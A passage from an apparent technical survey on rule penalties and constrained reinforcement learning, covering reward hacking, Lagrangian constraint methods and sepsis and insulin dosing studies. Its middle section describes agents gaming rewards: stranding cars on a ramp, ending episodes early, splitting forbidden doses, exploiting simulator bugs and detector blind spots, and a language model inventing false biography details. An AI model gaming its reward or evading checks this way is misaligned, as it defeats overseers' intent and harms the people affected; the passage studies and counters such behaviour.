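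The zero needs qualification. The priority check only requires the car to start slowing down, so a car can pass without giving way. The tests used stored images, so the model never had to continue driving from where its decisions had put it. The same kind of automated check also produced both the reward and the test result. If the vision system that reads each image misses a pedestrian, the priority rule doesn't apply, and the model passes in both training and testing.

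### Conditions for learning a rule from penalties

Several things made the priority rule easy to learn. The model broke it constantly at first, so training included many violations to learn from. The model got feedback immediately after each action. The pedestrian was usually visible in the image, and the model could always brake.

Following distance is harder because it also depends on what the vehicle in front does. If the car is already much too close, all four proposed actions may fail to restore the gap in the short time the program looks ahead. All four then break the rule and receive the same rule score. Since the model learns by comparing the four, it learns nothing from the rule in that scene. Dagda and colleagues found that violations of this rule fluctuated between 8% and 16% during training, with no clear downward trend.

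The two sepsis studies differ in a similar way. Retraining reduced large vasopressor jumps by 77.5% in one study, while the 30-point penalty for four dangerous treatments in the other removed only about 6% of the original system's violations. Both systems had many violations to learn from, and both penalties applied to the decision that broke the rule. But the agent in the vasopressor study received the change in dose as an input and had three intermediate doses available whenever a jump was forbidden. The system in the other study may have been unable to tell when a rule applied, and may sometimes have had no safe treatment to choose.

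A designer can check these conditions before training. One example is the rule against giving correction insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL. In a simulator, an agent that picks one of its four doses at random breaks this rule at three out of four low readings, and it receives the penalty immediately. The glucose reading is part of the state, and the agent can always give no insulin. A moderate penalty should therefore work well. If the agent learns from hospital records instead, forbidden doses may be too rare for a penalty of any size to teach the rule.

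## How policies keep the penalty low and still defeat the rule

An agent can also learn to avoid a penalty without doing what the expert wanted. Suppose a hospital penalises correction insulin given when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, and the agent responds by giving large doses at 72. The log contains no violations, but patients' glucose still falls dangerously low. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. Knox and colleagues dislike both terms because the terms imply that the agent is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed reward.

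Gaming doesn't show up as violations in the log, unlike the failures described so far, in which the penalty is too small or training fails to teach the rule. A larger penalty doesn't help because the agent isn't incurring it.

### Cars that never merge

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately produced reward gaming in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards, or proxies, for four simulators, which covered traffic, blood glucose, COVID restrictions and an Atari game. Each proxy stood in for a "true" reward that the researchers used only for scoring. They trained neural networks of many sizes on the proxies. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

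In one traffic task, the agent controls cars that join a highway from a ramp. The true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration, but the proxy replaces commute time with average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there.

Suppose 20 highway cars drive at 30 m/s if the car on the ramp stands still, and all 21 cars drive at 27 m/s if it merges. The average speed is 28.6 m/s when the ramp car stands still, so a policy rewarded for average speed earns more by stranding that car's passengers.

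For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, including three in traffic, the drop came suddenly at a particular size, so a team that had tested only smaller agents would have had little warning. The true reward also dropped when the traffic agent could set its acceleration in finer steps, while its proxy reward stayed about the same. The two rewards were positively correlated in nearly every task, so checking that they usually agree would not have caught most of these cases. In the Atari game, however, larger networks scored higher on both rewards.

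In the glucose task, the agent chose an insulin dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The proxy was a medical measure of glucose risk, and the true reward was based on the patient's expected bill, at $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin. Larger networks lowered the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more. At those prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. Many doctors would prefer the larger networks' treatment, so this counts as gaming only if the goal is to save the patient money.

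Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, swapped the two, making health the true reward and cost the proxy. Their agent saved money but accumulated about eight times as much health risk as an ordinary treatment policy. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses two true rewards for the same simulator, one of which flags glucose readings below 70 separately. Researchers therefore disagree about what the glucose agent should optimize, even in a benchmark.

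None of these simulators included a penalty for doing something an expert had prohibited. They show how agents exploit flawed rewards in general, but agents exploit penalties in more specific ways.

### Staying inside the limit

A threshold gives the same score to everything on its permitted side, like the sepsis rule that any dose of vasopressor satisfies.

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, looked for this effect in driving benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, a planner called Plan-R1 scored higher overall, but its peak jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) rose by 0.14 to 0.21 m/s³. The increase stayed within the permitted range, so the pass-or-fail comfort check barely registered it. In another test, two other planners used only about a third of the allowed motion on average, so they weren't operating close to the limit.

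A graded score may not fix the problem, because it can keep the original check's other flaws. The simulator in one benchmark smooths a planned path before scoring it. Zhu and colleagues removed more than 70% of the wobble from one planner's paths, and the average score changed by less than 0.01. That planner still scored higher than its predecessor under three graded versions of the comfort check, because these versions also measured the motion after smoothing.

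### Moving the harm to something unmeasured

The same benchmark's original score gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of similar trajectories; in each, one car followed the lane and the other drove against it. The wrong-way cars travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the lane, and the mean difference in score between the two was about 0.00002.

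Trained planners showed the same pattern, but to a much smaller degree. Reinforcement learning raised one planner's score from 0.863 to 0.905 and lowered its direction compliance from 0.980 to 0.967. Another planner, NoRD, improved on both measures, so a variable left out of the score can get worse but does not always do so.

A total score can also look high when one of the qualities it measures has gotten worse. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a language model wrote biographies and earned points for detail, correctness and other qualities. Training raised the detail score from 0.30 to 0.96 and cut the correctness score from 0.23 to 0.11, but the total still looked high. The model had learned to add exact dates and places that were often false.

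A policy can exploit gaps between the times a penalty checks, just as it can exploit variables the penalty leaves out. One driving score checks a planned path only at three and five seconds, so the path could stray in between. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds checks at one, two and four seconds as a precaution, and does not report an agent exploiting the gaps.

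### Ending the episode, or never starting the task

An agent that loses points at every step can lose fewer by ending the episode early. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) saw this risk in the reward they used in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*. Their agent lost points every five minutes according to the patient's glucose risk, including 25 points at a reading of 70 or 280 mg/dL. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, holding a patient at 280 indefinitely would lose a discounted total of 2,500 points. The simulation stopped if glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000, and the losses stopped with it, so an agent could have gained by quickly driving a patient to a lethal reading. To prevent this, Fox and colleagues subtracted 100,000 points when the simulation ended that way.

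*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) describes a simulated pendulum that accumulated costs until it left a permitted region. Optimisation could settle on a policy that drove the pendulum out of the region to stop the costs.

One solution is a terminal penalty. *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Using Differentiable Simulation* (2024) found that a 200-point penalty also helped a four-legged robot learn its task. Another solution is to reward the agent for every step it survives. Fox and colleagues did this when they adapted trained controllers to new patients, adding 100 points per step and dropping the terminal penalty. *CaT* (2024) relies on the same principle for legged robots, because cutting off future rewards after a violation deters the agent only if those rewards are worth having.

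This deterrent can be too strong. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes agents whose episodes ended whenever a human stepped in. Even with no penalty for interventions, the agents learned to avoid them above all else, and their success rate collapsed.

An agent can also keep its penalty low by not attempting the task, like the cars that learned to stay parked. The walking robot in *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) tended to halt in front of stepping stones and balance beams to avoid falling, so its designers added a bonus for moving at close to the commanded speed. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that a driving agent whose only feedback was a collision penalty ended up barely moving.

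### Splitting a forbidden action into permitted ones

Suppose a rule forbids correction doses above 4 units. An agent that acts every hour could give 2 units four times, for a total of 8, without breaking the rule. The penalty on vasopressor jumps of more than 0.75 µg/kg/min has the same gap, because the agent could reach the top dose in two smaller steps. If the steps are only minutes apart, the patient's blood pressure may react much as it would to a single jump.

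Limiting the total over several hours works for insulin, which builds up in the body, but a total is the wrong measure for other harms. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), an agent earned reward for creating risky situations around a mobile robot, so that engineers could find weaknesses. Because the reward accumulated, the agent kept repeating medium-risk situations. When the researchers scored only the riskiest moment, the agent stopped repeating them and the tests found more collisions.

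### Exploiting the simulator or the violation detector

Some of the Atari agents that Pan and colleagues trained found a bug that froze their plane at the start of the level. The game clock kept running, so the agents earned points for staying alive without shooting.

Learned simulators are especially easy to exploit. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) trained walking policies inside simulators built from 10,000 rows of recorded walking that included no falls. In the single-network simulators, at most one episode in 512 ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in a physics simulation. A penalty for falls would almost never have applied in the learned simulators because they were built without examples of falling.

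Training on real hardware removes this problem. *The Open Ant* (2026) reports simulator exploits only in its early transfers from simulation, though training wore holes in the robot's feet.

Violation detectors have blind spots too. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studied language models that could game their reward in ways a detector caught and in ways it missed. Penalising the gaming it caught led to a high rate of the gaming it missed. A penalty based on a car's camera could have the same effect if the camera misses some pedestrians and the car is rewarded for not slowing down.

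### Would a constraint, mask or shield have stopped it?

Because all four encodings rely on the same test for a violation, most forms of gaming survive a change of encoding.

| Case | Constrained MDP | Mask or shield |
|---|---|---|
| Rougher driving within the comfort limit | No, the cost stays at zero | No, every action passes |
| Cars stranded on the ramp | Only with a limit on waiting | Only with a rule on waiting |
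| Driving the wrong way | Only with a rule on direction | Only with a rule on direction |
| Ending a glucose episode early | Only if ending it carries a cost | Partly, by blocking insulin at low glucose |
| Several small doses (constructed) | Only if the cost uses the running total | Only if the check uses the running total |
| Robot halting before an obstacle | Only with a minimum for progress | No, if standing still is permitted |
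| Falls missing from a learned simulator | No, if the cost comes from that simulator | Only with a separate way to predict falls |

Even in a constrained MDP, a policy can keep its cost low by ending episodes early, because a shorter episode has less time to accumulate cost. Laidlaw and colleagues criticize constrained methods more broadly for shifting the difficulty from writing a reward to writing constraints.

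Changing how a rule is encoded doesn't help if the rule itself is wrong. *PhySA* (2026) initially deducted points from a humanoid robot whenever its body was below 1.1 metres, a threshold copied from a taller simulated body. The new robot was only 0.793 metres tall, so it lost 10 points at every step whatever it did. If the rule had been a constraint, no policy would have satisfied it, and if a shield had enforced it, no action would have counted as safe. *PhySA* fixed the problem by rescaling the threshold to 0.61 metres. Similarly, a traffic rule with a missing exception has to be corrected by someone who knows what the rule is for.

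### Measuring what the reward leaves out

Existing countermeasures reduce gaming but don't eliminate it. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, studied gaming in 15 environments. They cut its frequency by up to 54.6% in controlled tests but expect more difficulty in practice, partly because of false alarms.

The easiest countermeasure is to pair each penalised quantity with one that would get worse if the agent gamed it. Designers could pair average speed with the longest wait on the ramp, and low-glucose violations with total insulin. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging such measures separately from the training reward. The biography results show why, since the drop in correctness was visible only when the total was broken into its parts.

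Adding the second measure to the reward can also help. When one driving system searched for paths using a newer score that included direction, its compliance rose slightly. But the policy is then trained to optimize that measure too, so designers should keep some measures out of training.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another approach is to limit how far the agent may depart from a policy that people already trust. Laidlaw and colleagues reason that a proxy usually tracks the true goal in familiar situations and fails in unfamiliar ones. Human drivers rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely, for example, so average speed is a reasonable measure of human traffic. Their method maximises:

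$$J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

*J* is the return under the proxy reward R̃, and μ is how often a policy reaches each combination of state and action. χ² measures how far the new policy's frequencies are from the trusted policy's, and it grows rapidly when the agent often visits situations the trusted policy seldom reaches. σ is the spread of the proxy reward under the trusted policy, and *r* is its correlation with the true reward there, so a better proxy needs a weaker limit.

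The table gives the median true reward, in thousands, over five training runs. Higher is better.

| Training method | Glucose | Merging traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −72.6 | −2.28 |
| Proxy alone | −599.0 | −57.38 |
| Proxy, with a limit on differences in action | −74.8 | −1.29 |
| Proxy, with the χ² limit above | −47.6 | −1.15 |
| True reward | −43.4 | −0.93 |

In both tasks, the χ² limit achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. Limiting only the agent's actions failed in the glucose task, because an agent can stay close to the trusted policy at every step, giving slightly less insulin each time, until the patient's glucose is far out of range.

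These are the best results from several strengths of the limit, as measured by the true reward, which a designer would not have. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) raise this objection in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They also found that agents trained with the limit still reached some situations the trusted policy never did, because the network that estimated the departure from that policy had too little training. Their alternative trains the agent against the worst true reward consistent with an assumed correlation between the proxy and true rewards, and it did better in the worst case.

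An agent kept close to a trusted policy also copies that policy's faults. For example, one kept close to the clinicians' decisions in the sepsis records would still leave many cases of very low blood pressure untreated.

Designers can treat an agent's departures from a trusted policy as a warning instead of limiting them. Pan and colleagues built detectors that compared the agent's actions with those of the trusted policy. They scored the detectors on a scale where guessing gets 50%. One reached 88.9% on a traffic task, but every detector fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks.

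### Comparing a suspicious trajectory with a corrected one

Knox and colleagues suggest a more direct check, which is to take a trajectory that looks wrong, change it as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour, and calculate the return of both versions. If the bad version has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. In the constructed ramp example, the average speed is 28.6 m/s with the stranded car and 27 m/s in the corrected version, so calculating the two returns is enough to reveal the loophole.

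If the corrected behaviour earns more reward than the original, the reward ranks the two correctly and the problem is more likely to be in training. That distinction would help diagnose why the agents Jaeger and colleagues trained on an older driving reward sometimes learned to wait at green lights. Knox and colleagues proposed the check but did not test it on learned policies. It also requires a simulator that can show how other road users would respond to the corrected behaviour.

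*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method for correcting a flawed reward. The method trains an agent on that reward, then collects feedback on whether one of the agent's trajectories is better or worse than one from a reference policy. When the feedback contradicts the reward, the method learns a correction that mainly lowers the reward for the worse trajectory. It then retrains the agent and repeats these steps.

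The repaired rewards produced agents that beat the reference policy in all four environments, including glucose and traffic. But the answers about which trajectory was better came from the true reward with some random error, and no clinician took part. A glucose trajectory has 5,760 five-minute steps, so a real expert would have to compare two 20-day records for each answer. Training longer on the repaired glucose reward eventually made the agent worse.

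Anyone making such comparisons needs to see the reward as well as the behaviour. In *BenchShield* (2026), a language model judged whether 40 recordings of software agents contained gaming, without seeing how the agents had earned their reward. It was right 36.4% of the time, missing most of the recordings that contained gaming and flagging most of those that didn't.

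## Setting a violation limit with a constrained MDP

A constrained MDP (CMDP) lets the designer set a limit on the average number of violations, and the training algorithm searches for the penalty per violation that meets it. With a fixed penalty, the designer has to choose how many points to subtract for each violation and then find out how many violations result.

### Three updates of the multiplier

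The most common algorithms combine return and cost in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \ \mathbb{E}[\text{return}] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] - d\big)$$

Here *d* is the limit and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. While λ stays fixed, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of λ points per unit of cost. The algorithm runs a batch of episodes, improves the policy under the current penalty, and then adjusts the multiplier according to the batch's average cost *C*:

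$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\big)$$

The step size η controls how strongly the multiplier reacts. Suppose the insulin agent may give at most 0.1 forbidden doses per stay on average, η is 5 and λ starts at zero. Three updates might look like this:

| Update | Forbidden doses per stay | Difference from the limit | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | +0.50 | 0 + 2.50 = 2.50 |
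| 2 | 0.40 | +0.30 | 2.50 + 1.50 = 4.00 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 4.00 − 0.25 = 3.75 |

After the first update, the penalty for a forbidden dose is 2.5 points, so the agent still gives one if it expects three more in-range readings as a result. At a penalty of 4 points, three more readings are no longer enough, and violations fall below the limit, so the third update lowers the penalty slightly. If training settles, the multiplier ends up near the shadow price, without the designer having to know that price. Training may not settle when policies tie, as the safe and risky policies did at a penalty of exactly 10 points.

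The finished multiplier is still a penalty weight, so nothing at the bedside enforces the limit.

### Stating a rate instead of searching for weights

The effect of a 3-point penalty depends on the size of the reward. If the designer doubles the points for an in-range reading, the penalty counts half as much relative to the reward. A limit of 0.1 forbidden doses per stay keeps its meaning after the same change, because training ends with a multiplier twice as large.

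In direct behaviour specification, which Roger Girgis, Christopher Pal and others proposed in 2021, the designer writes a yes-or-no test for each behaviour, and the cost is 1 whenever the agent fails it. The average cost is then the violation rate, so the designer can set the limit for any behaviour as a percentage. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) applies this approach to driving and compares specifying violation rates with setting weights by hand.

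The model takes in images and text and had already learned to plan routes by imitation. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on about 11,000 recorded scenes from the driving benchmark NAVSIM-v2. Three rules each had a violation limit of 1%: no at-fault collisions, no leaving the drivable area and no driving in the wrong direction. The reward covered progress, comfort and similar goals.

For comparison, the researchers also trained the model on weighted sums of the same signals. One version weighted the four signals equally. Another used "informed" weights based on the imitation-trained model's behaviour, with 80% on staying in the drivable area, the rule that model broke most often. The table gives violation rates in difficult real scenes held out for testing.

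| Training | At-fault collision | Outside drivable area | Wrong direction | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7% | 21.1% | 2.2% | 0.84 |
| Equal weights | 9.2% | 33.9% | 10.0% | 0.95 |
| Informed weights | 6.8% | 23.5% | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Limits of 1% | 4.3% | 7.2% | 1.1% | 0.80 |

Both weighted sums made the model progress faster but break all three rules more often than before. Even 80% of the weight was too little to keep it from leaving the drivable area more often. Setting limits cut those departures by two thirds but slowed progress somewhat. Only two sets of weights were tried, and a longer search might have found better ones, but the main advantage of setting a limit is that it avoids that search.

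The model trained with limits still exceeded all three on the test scenes. In artificial scenes where it had to recover from a bad position, it caused collisions in 14.7% of cases and left the drivable area in 17.0%. The 1% limits were targets for training, and treating them as the model's safety record would greatly overstate its safety.

### Why the order of combining signals matters

Girgis and colleagues also found that a small choice in the code can stop the multipliers from working. Their training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several possible drives for the same scene and normalises each drive's score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. With a reward and several costs, a programmer can either combine the signals and then normalise the total, or normalise each signal before combining them.

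Combining first is the more obvious choice, but it changes the weights. If λ_k is the weight that training has set for signal *k*, the weight that actually applies to the normalised signal is:

$$\tilde\lambda_k = \lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_S}$$

Here σ_k is the standard deviation of that signal within the group, and σ_S is the standard deviation of the combined total. The more a signal varies, the more influence it has.

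Suppose one drive in a group of eight leaves the road, so the cost has a standard deviation of 0.33. The reward has a standard deviation of 2 and is uncorrelated with the cost. If both signals have a weight of 0.5, their effective weights are 0.99 for the reward and 0.16 for the cost. Because there are too many violations, the cost's weight then rises to 0.8 and the reward's falls to 0.2. The effective weights become 0.83 for the reward and 0.55 for the cost, so the reward still counts for more.

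Similarly, when the researchers in the driving experiment combined the signals before normalising them, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but compliance stayed below the target while progress kept increasing. Normalising first reduced departures from the drivable area in the real test scenes from 11.3% to 7.2%.

The distortion can also make an agent too cautious. In a small grid world with separate 1% limits on stepping into lava and running down the battery, combining first pushed both rates almost to zero, even though the multipliers were small. Normalising first let the agent use the violations the limits allowed.

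When every drive in the group breaks the rule, as happened with following distance in the model that Dagda and colleagues trained, neither order helps and a larger multiplier makes no difference.

### Oscillation, and how newer algorithms reduce it

The multiplier rises only after the agent has broken the rule too often. Belouadah and colleagues describe the result as a lag. Early in training, the multiplier is too small and the agent is unsafe. The multiplier then overshoots and the agent becomes too cautious, so the multiplier falls and violations return.

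Trust-region methods try to avoid the problem by predicting the policy's cost after an update before making it. The best known is constrained policy optimization (CPO), from 2017. It considers only small changes to the policy, uses recent episodes to estimate how each would affect return and cost, and picks the one with the highest estimated return that is predicted to meet the limit. The calculation takes a lot of compute, and the prediction can be wrong.

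Another remedy is PID (proportional, integral, derivative) control, a method from control engineering. The ordinary multiplier is a running total of past violations above the limit. PID control keeps this total and adds one term for the current excess and another for how fast violations are changing. If violations are rising quickly, the penalty can grow before the total becomes large.

Belouadah and colleagues' own method, CSPO, adds a temporary extra penalty while the agent is over the limit. The correction is gentler where a small change in the policy has a large effect on cost, to avoid overshooting. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, instead give the agent a small bonus for staying below the limit, which turns smoothly into a penalty above it. They cap the bonus because an agent that kept earning more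 for extra caution might never attempt its task.

Researchers mostly compare these methods on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from 2019, and its successor, Safety Gymnasium. In the navigation tasks, a robot drives to a goal while avoiding hazards. In the running tasks, robots such as a humanoid or a four-legged "ant" earn reward for moving forward but must stay within a speed limit. The usual limit on violations is an average cost of 25 per episode. A navigation episode lasts 1,000 steps, so if each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, the robot may be unsafe for an average of 2.5% of the steps.

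Belouadah and colleagues tested 12 methods on nine of these tasks. The ordinary multiplier, combined with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, exceeded the limit on four tasks, with average costs between 25.5 and 30.5. CPO's average cost reached 33.3 on a task where a car has to press buttons. The PID version usually ended close to 25, but in one navigation task its return was only 6.4, compared with 21.8 for the ordinary multiplier. CSPO stayed below 25 on all nine tasks, and on most of them it had the highest return of any method within the limit.

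Setting a limit removes the need to tune the penalty, but the algorithm that enforces the limit usually adds other numbers to tune. For CSPO, the researchers set the strength of the correction to 0.85 for running and 0.3 for navigation, though they also propose a version that adjusts it automatically.

An average cost is also the wrong measure for a rule that a robot must never break, such as a motor's torque limit.

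### What a limit on the average allows

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, measured how far single episodes can exceed a limit on average cost, using a Safety Gymnasium task in which a car drives to goals. Their ordinary Lagrangian agent had an average cost of 19.2, below the limit of 25, but 29% of episodes exceeded 25, with an average cost of 48.1. The remaining episodes must have averaged about 7, so the agent met its limit by offsetting bad episodes with very safe ones.

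In a hospital, those episodes are different patients. Suppose one patient in ten has kidney failure, and the insulin agent gives each of them one forbidden dose per stay and no one else any. The average is exactly 0.1 per stay, so the agent meets its limit even though all the harm falls on the patients with kidney failure.

A simulation of sepsis treatment suggests that results can vary widely between patients. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) built simulators of individual patients from intensive care records and trained policies with a Lagrangian method. Safety meant keeping blood lactate below 4 mmol/L. When a policy trained on a model of the whole population treated 70 new simulated patients, with decisions at fixed intervals, lactate was in the safe range 89% of the time on average, but the standard deviation between patients was 29 percentage points. The largest standard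 deviation possible with that average is about 31 points, so most patients must have been safe nearly all the time and roughly one in ten almost never.

Policies trained separately on each patient's own simulator did better, with 97% safe time and a standard deviation of 13 points. But a hospital can't build an accurate simulator of a patient who has just arrived. Setting a separate cost and limit for each vulnerable group is more practical, though someone has to name the groups beforehand.

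The policy can also exceed the limit during training. Even with CSPO, which was designed for quick recovery, simulated runners that had gone over the limit took an average of two to seven rounds of training to get back under it. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argue that this makes average limits inadequate for cars. They add a second constraint, which requires the car's next few positions to be safe, and train a network to check it. Training then targets dangerous moments as well as total violations. But the new constraint also has a Lagrange multiplier, so its penalty rises only after the car violates it.

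### Limits on probability, tail risk and every state

Designers can choose a stricter kind of limit, but different kinds rule out different policies. For example, two policies might each give ten forbidden doses in 100 hospital stays, one by giving a single dose in each of ten stays and the other by giving all ten in one stay.

| Limit | One dose in each of ten stays | Ten doses in one stay |
|---|---|---|
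| Average of at most 0.1 doses per stay | Allowed | Allowed |
| At most 5% of stays with any forbidden dose | Ruled out (10%) | Allowed (1%) |
| Average of at most 2 doses in the worst 1% of stays | Allowed (1) | Ruled out (10) |
| No forbidden dose in any state | Ruled out | Ruled out |

A limit on probability depends on how many patients are affected, but not on how badly. A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst cases, can rule out a policy that endangers one patient severely while allowing one that endangers ten patients slightly. Which of these policies is worse is a medical question. The insulin rule forbids every such dose, so only the last row matches the guideline.

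To stay within a limit in each episode, an agent needs a record of how much of its budget it has used. Budget-tracking methods add this running total to the state. The agent can then act differently in otherwise identical states, depending on how much of the budget is left.

The running total also lets a designer penalise only the episodes that exceed the cost limit. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues) gives a small example. In essence, one route earns 8 points at a cost of 5, another earns 3 points at a cost of 3, and the limit is 4. An ordinary Lagrangian penalty applies to both routes, so its weight has to exceed 2.5 before the lower-cost route scores higher. If the penalty applies only to the route that breaks the limit, any weight above 1 is enough. A limit on the average cost would let the agent take the higher-cost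 route half the time, since the average of 5 and 3 is 4.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires combine budget tracking with a limit on the average amount by which episodes exceed the budget. Very safe episodes then no longer offset bad ones. They compared several versions on the car task with a budget of 25:

| Method | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
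| Ordinary Lagrangian | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Limit on excess, trained for many budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Limit on excess, trained for one budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

Lowering the share of episodes over budget from 29% to under 1% reduced the return by about a fifth. Even the strictest version exceeded the budget in seven episodes out of 1,000.

The version trained for many budgets also achieved some of the strongest results on Safety Gymnasium so far. It beat every method that Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared it with on all 16 navigation tasks, and matched or beat them on six running tasks. On the car task, the highest return they cite from an earlier method that met the limit without a model of the environment was 22.1. Their ordinary Lagrangian agent also beat that easily because it used the same improved learning algorithm, and it scored higher than the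 new method. Much of the progress in return therefore seems to come from better reinforcement learning in general. The new kind of limit mainly reduced the number and severity of bad episodes.

### Oxygen, urine output and lactate as costs

Clinical researchers have begun to use CMDPs for sepsis, where Festor and colleagues' penalty left most unsafe recommendations in place. In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) set limits on two signs of danger, each with its own cost: oxygen saturation below 92% and urine output below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour. The agent chooses doses of fluid and vasopressor, and its reward depends on an organ failure score.

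Unlike the earlier sepsis rules, which forbade treatments, these rules forbid patient states. A doctor can't directly set a patient's urine output, so the algorithm has to predict which doses lead to a safe level. Yan and colleagues used 18,923 intensive care stays to build a model that predicts a patient's next state from similar past cases, then trained the policy inside that model with CPO.

With only the two clinical limits, the policy reduced the number of unsafe states the model predicted, but its treatment advice was implausible and almost never matched clinicians' decisions. On the researchers' measure of how abruptly treatment changes, it scored about 12 times as high as the doctors for vasopressors and about 76 times as high for fluids. The policy had found treatments unlike any in the records, where the model's predictions meant little, so limits based on those predictions were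 unreliable too.

The researchers therefore added a third cost, which applies whenever the patient's state and treatment together fall outside the range of the records. A classifier they call a guardian detects these cases. With this third cost, agreement with clinicians rose to 55% and treatment changed about as smoothly as the doctors' did. Estimated mortality was 1.4%, compared with 6.3% for the doctors' treatment.

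That comparison needs caution because the mortality figures are estimates from past data, and no patient received the recommended treatment. The guardian also seems to account for much of the improvement. A policy with the guardian but no clinical limits had an estimated mortality of 2.3% and reduced the number of unsafe states.

Checking safety only at decision times can also miss a patient's deterioration in between. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), by the *MedGym* team, requires lactate to stay below a threshold at every moment with a stated probability. Since the algorithm can act only at a few decision times, it keeps a safety margin at each one in case lactate rises before the next. It also chooses when to make the next decision.

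The proof divides the permitted risk among the decisions. With *K* decisions and a total permitted risk of α, the chance of failing the stricter check at each decision can be at most:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\alpha}{2K}$$

For a total risk of 5% and eight decisions, that is about 0.3% per decision.

In the main experiment, CPO with eight evenly spaced decisions kept lactate below the threshold of 8.5 mmol/L in only 0.6% of simulated treatments. Its average lactate was 8.53 mmol/L, so a policy can average close to the limit and still violate it in nearly every run. With the safety margin and flexible timing, CPO was safe in all 500 runs. Flexible timing helped algorithms without constraints much less, and they were safe in 3% and 26% of runs.

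The experiment used a simulator of a single patient, and the threshold was more than twice the 4 mmol/L used in *MedGym*. The researchers replaced the margin from their proof with a constant because the calculated margin made training unstable. The result shows that the timing of decisions can matter as much as the choice of algorithm, but it gives little evidence of how safe the method would be on a ward.

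### Limits that no policy can meet

If no policy can satisfy the limit, the average cost stays above it and the multiplier keeps rising. The penalty eventually outweighs the reward, and the agent may abandon its task and still exceed the limit. The theory behind CSPO excludes this case by assuming that some policy keeps the average cost strictly below the limit.

A cost that only counts violations can't be negative, so it can never fall below a limit of zero. As a result, the multiplier never decreases. Each batch with a violation raises it, and a batch without any leaves it unchanged. Moghimi and Ávila Pires therefore allow a small tolerance above zero, so that the multiplier can come down again. Another safeguard is to cap the multiplier, as Belouadah and colleagues do. Girgis and colleagues rescale the weights on the reward and the costs so that they always add up to 1.

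These fixes keep training stable, but they don't help the agent meet an impossible limit. A multiplier that keeps rising is a warning that the limit may be too strict, or that the agent may lack the information or actions it needs to comply. For example, the multiplier could rise throughout training in a sepsis system that groups together patients with normal and very low blood pressure.

### Who chooses the limit

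Setting a violation limit instead of a penalty weight still requires a difficult choice. Safety Gymnasium's limit of 25 is a convention that makes results comparable. A hospital would have to justify its own limit, and anything above zero would be hard to defend for a rule with no exceptions.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires train an agent on budgets drawn at random between 0 and 30 and give it the budget as an input, so a user can choose or change the budget later without retraining. The user can also compare how much raising each budget would increase the return. In a harder car task with three separate costs, the agent achieved almost nothing with all budgets at zero (a return of −0.3) and still incurred a total cost of 4.3. Raising only the budget for moving vases too fast increased the return to 6.6, while raising only the budget for entering hazards increased it to 2.4.

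Such a comparison helps experts find a rule that greatly reduces return but provides little protection. It also encourages them to relax whichever rule brings the largest gain, which means trading that rule against reward again. A team can guard against this by having the experts set the limits for hard constraints before anyone sees the returns, and using the comparison only for preferences.

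## Blocking forbidden actions with masks and shields

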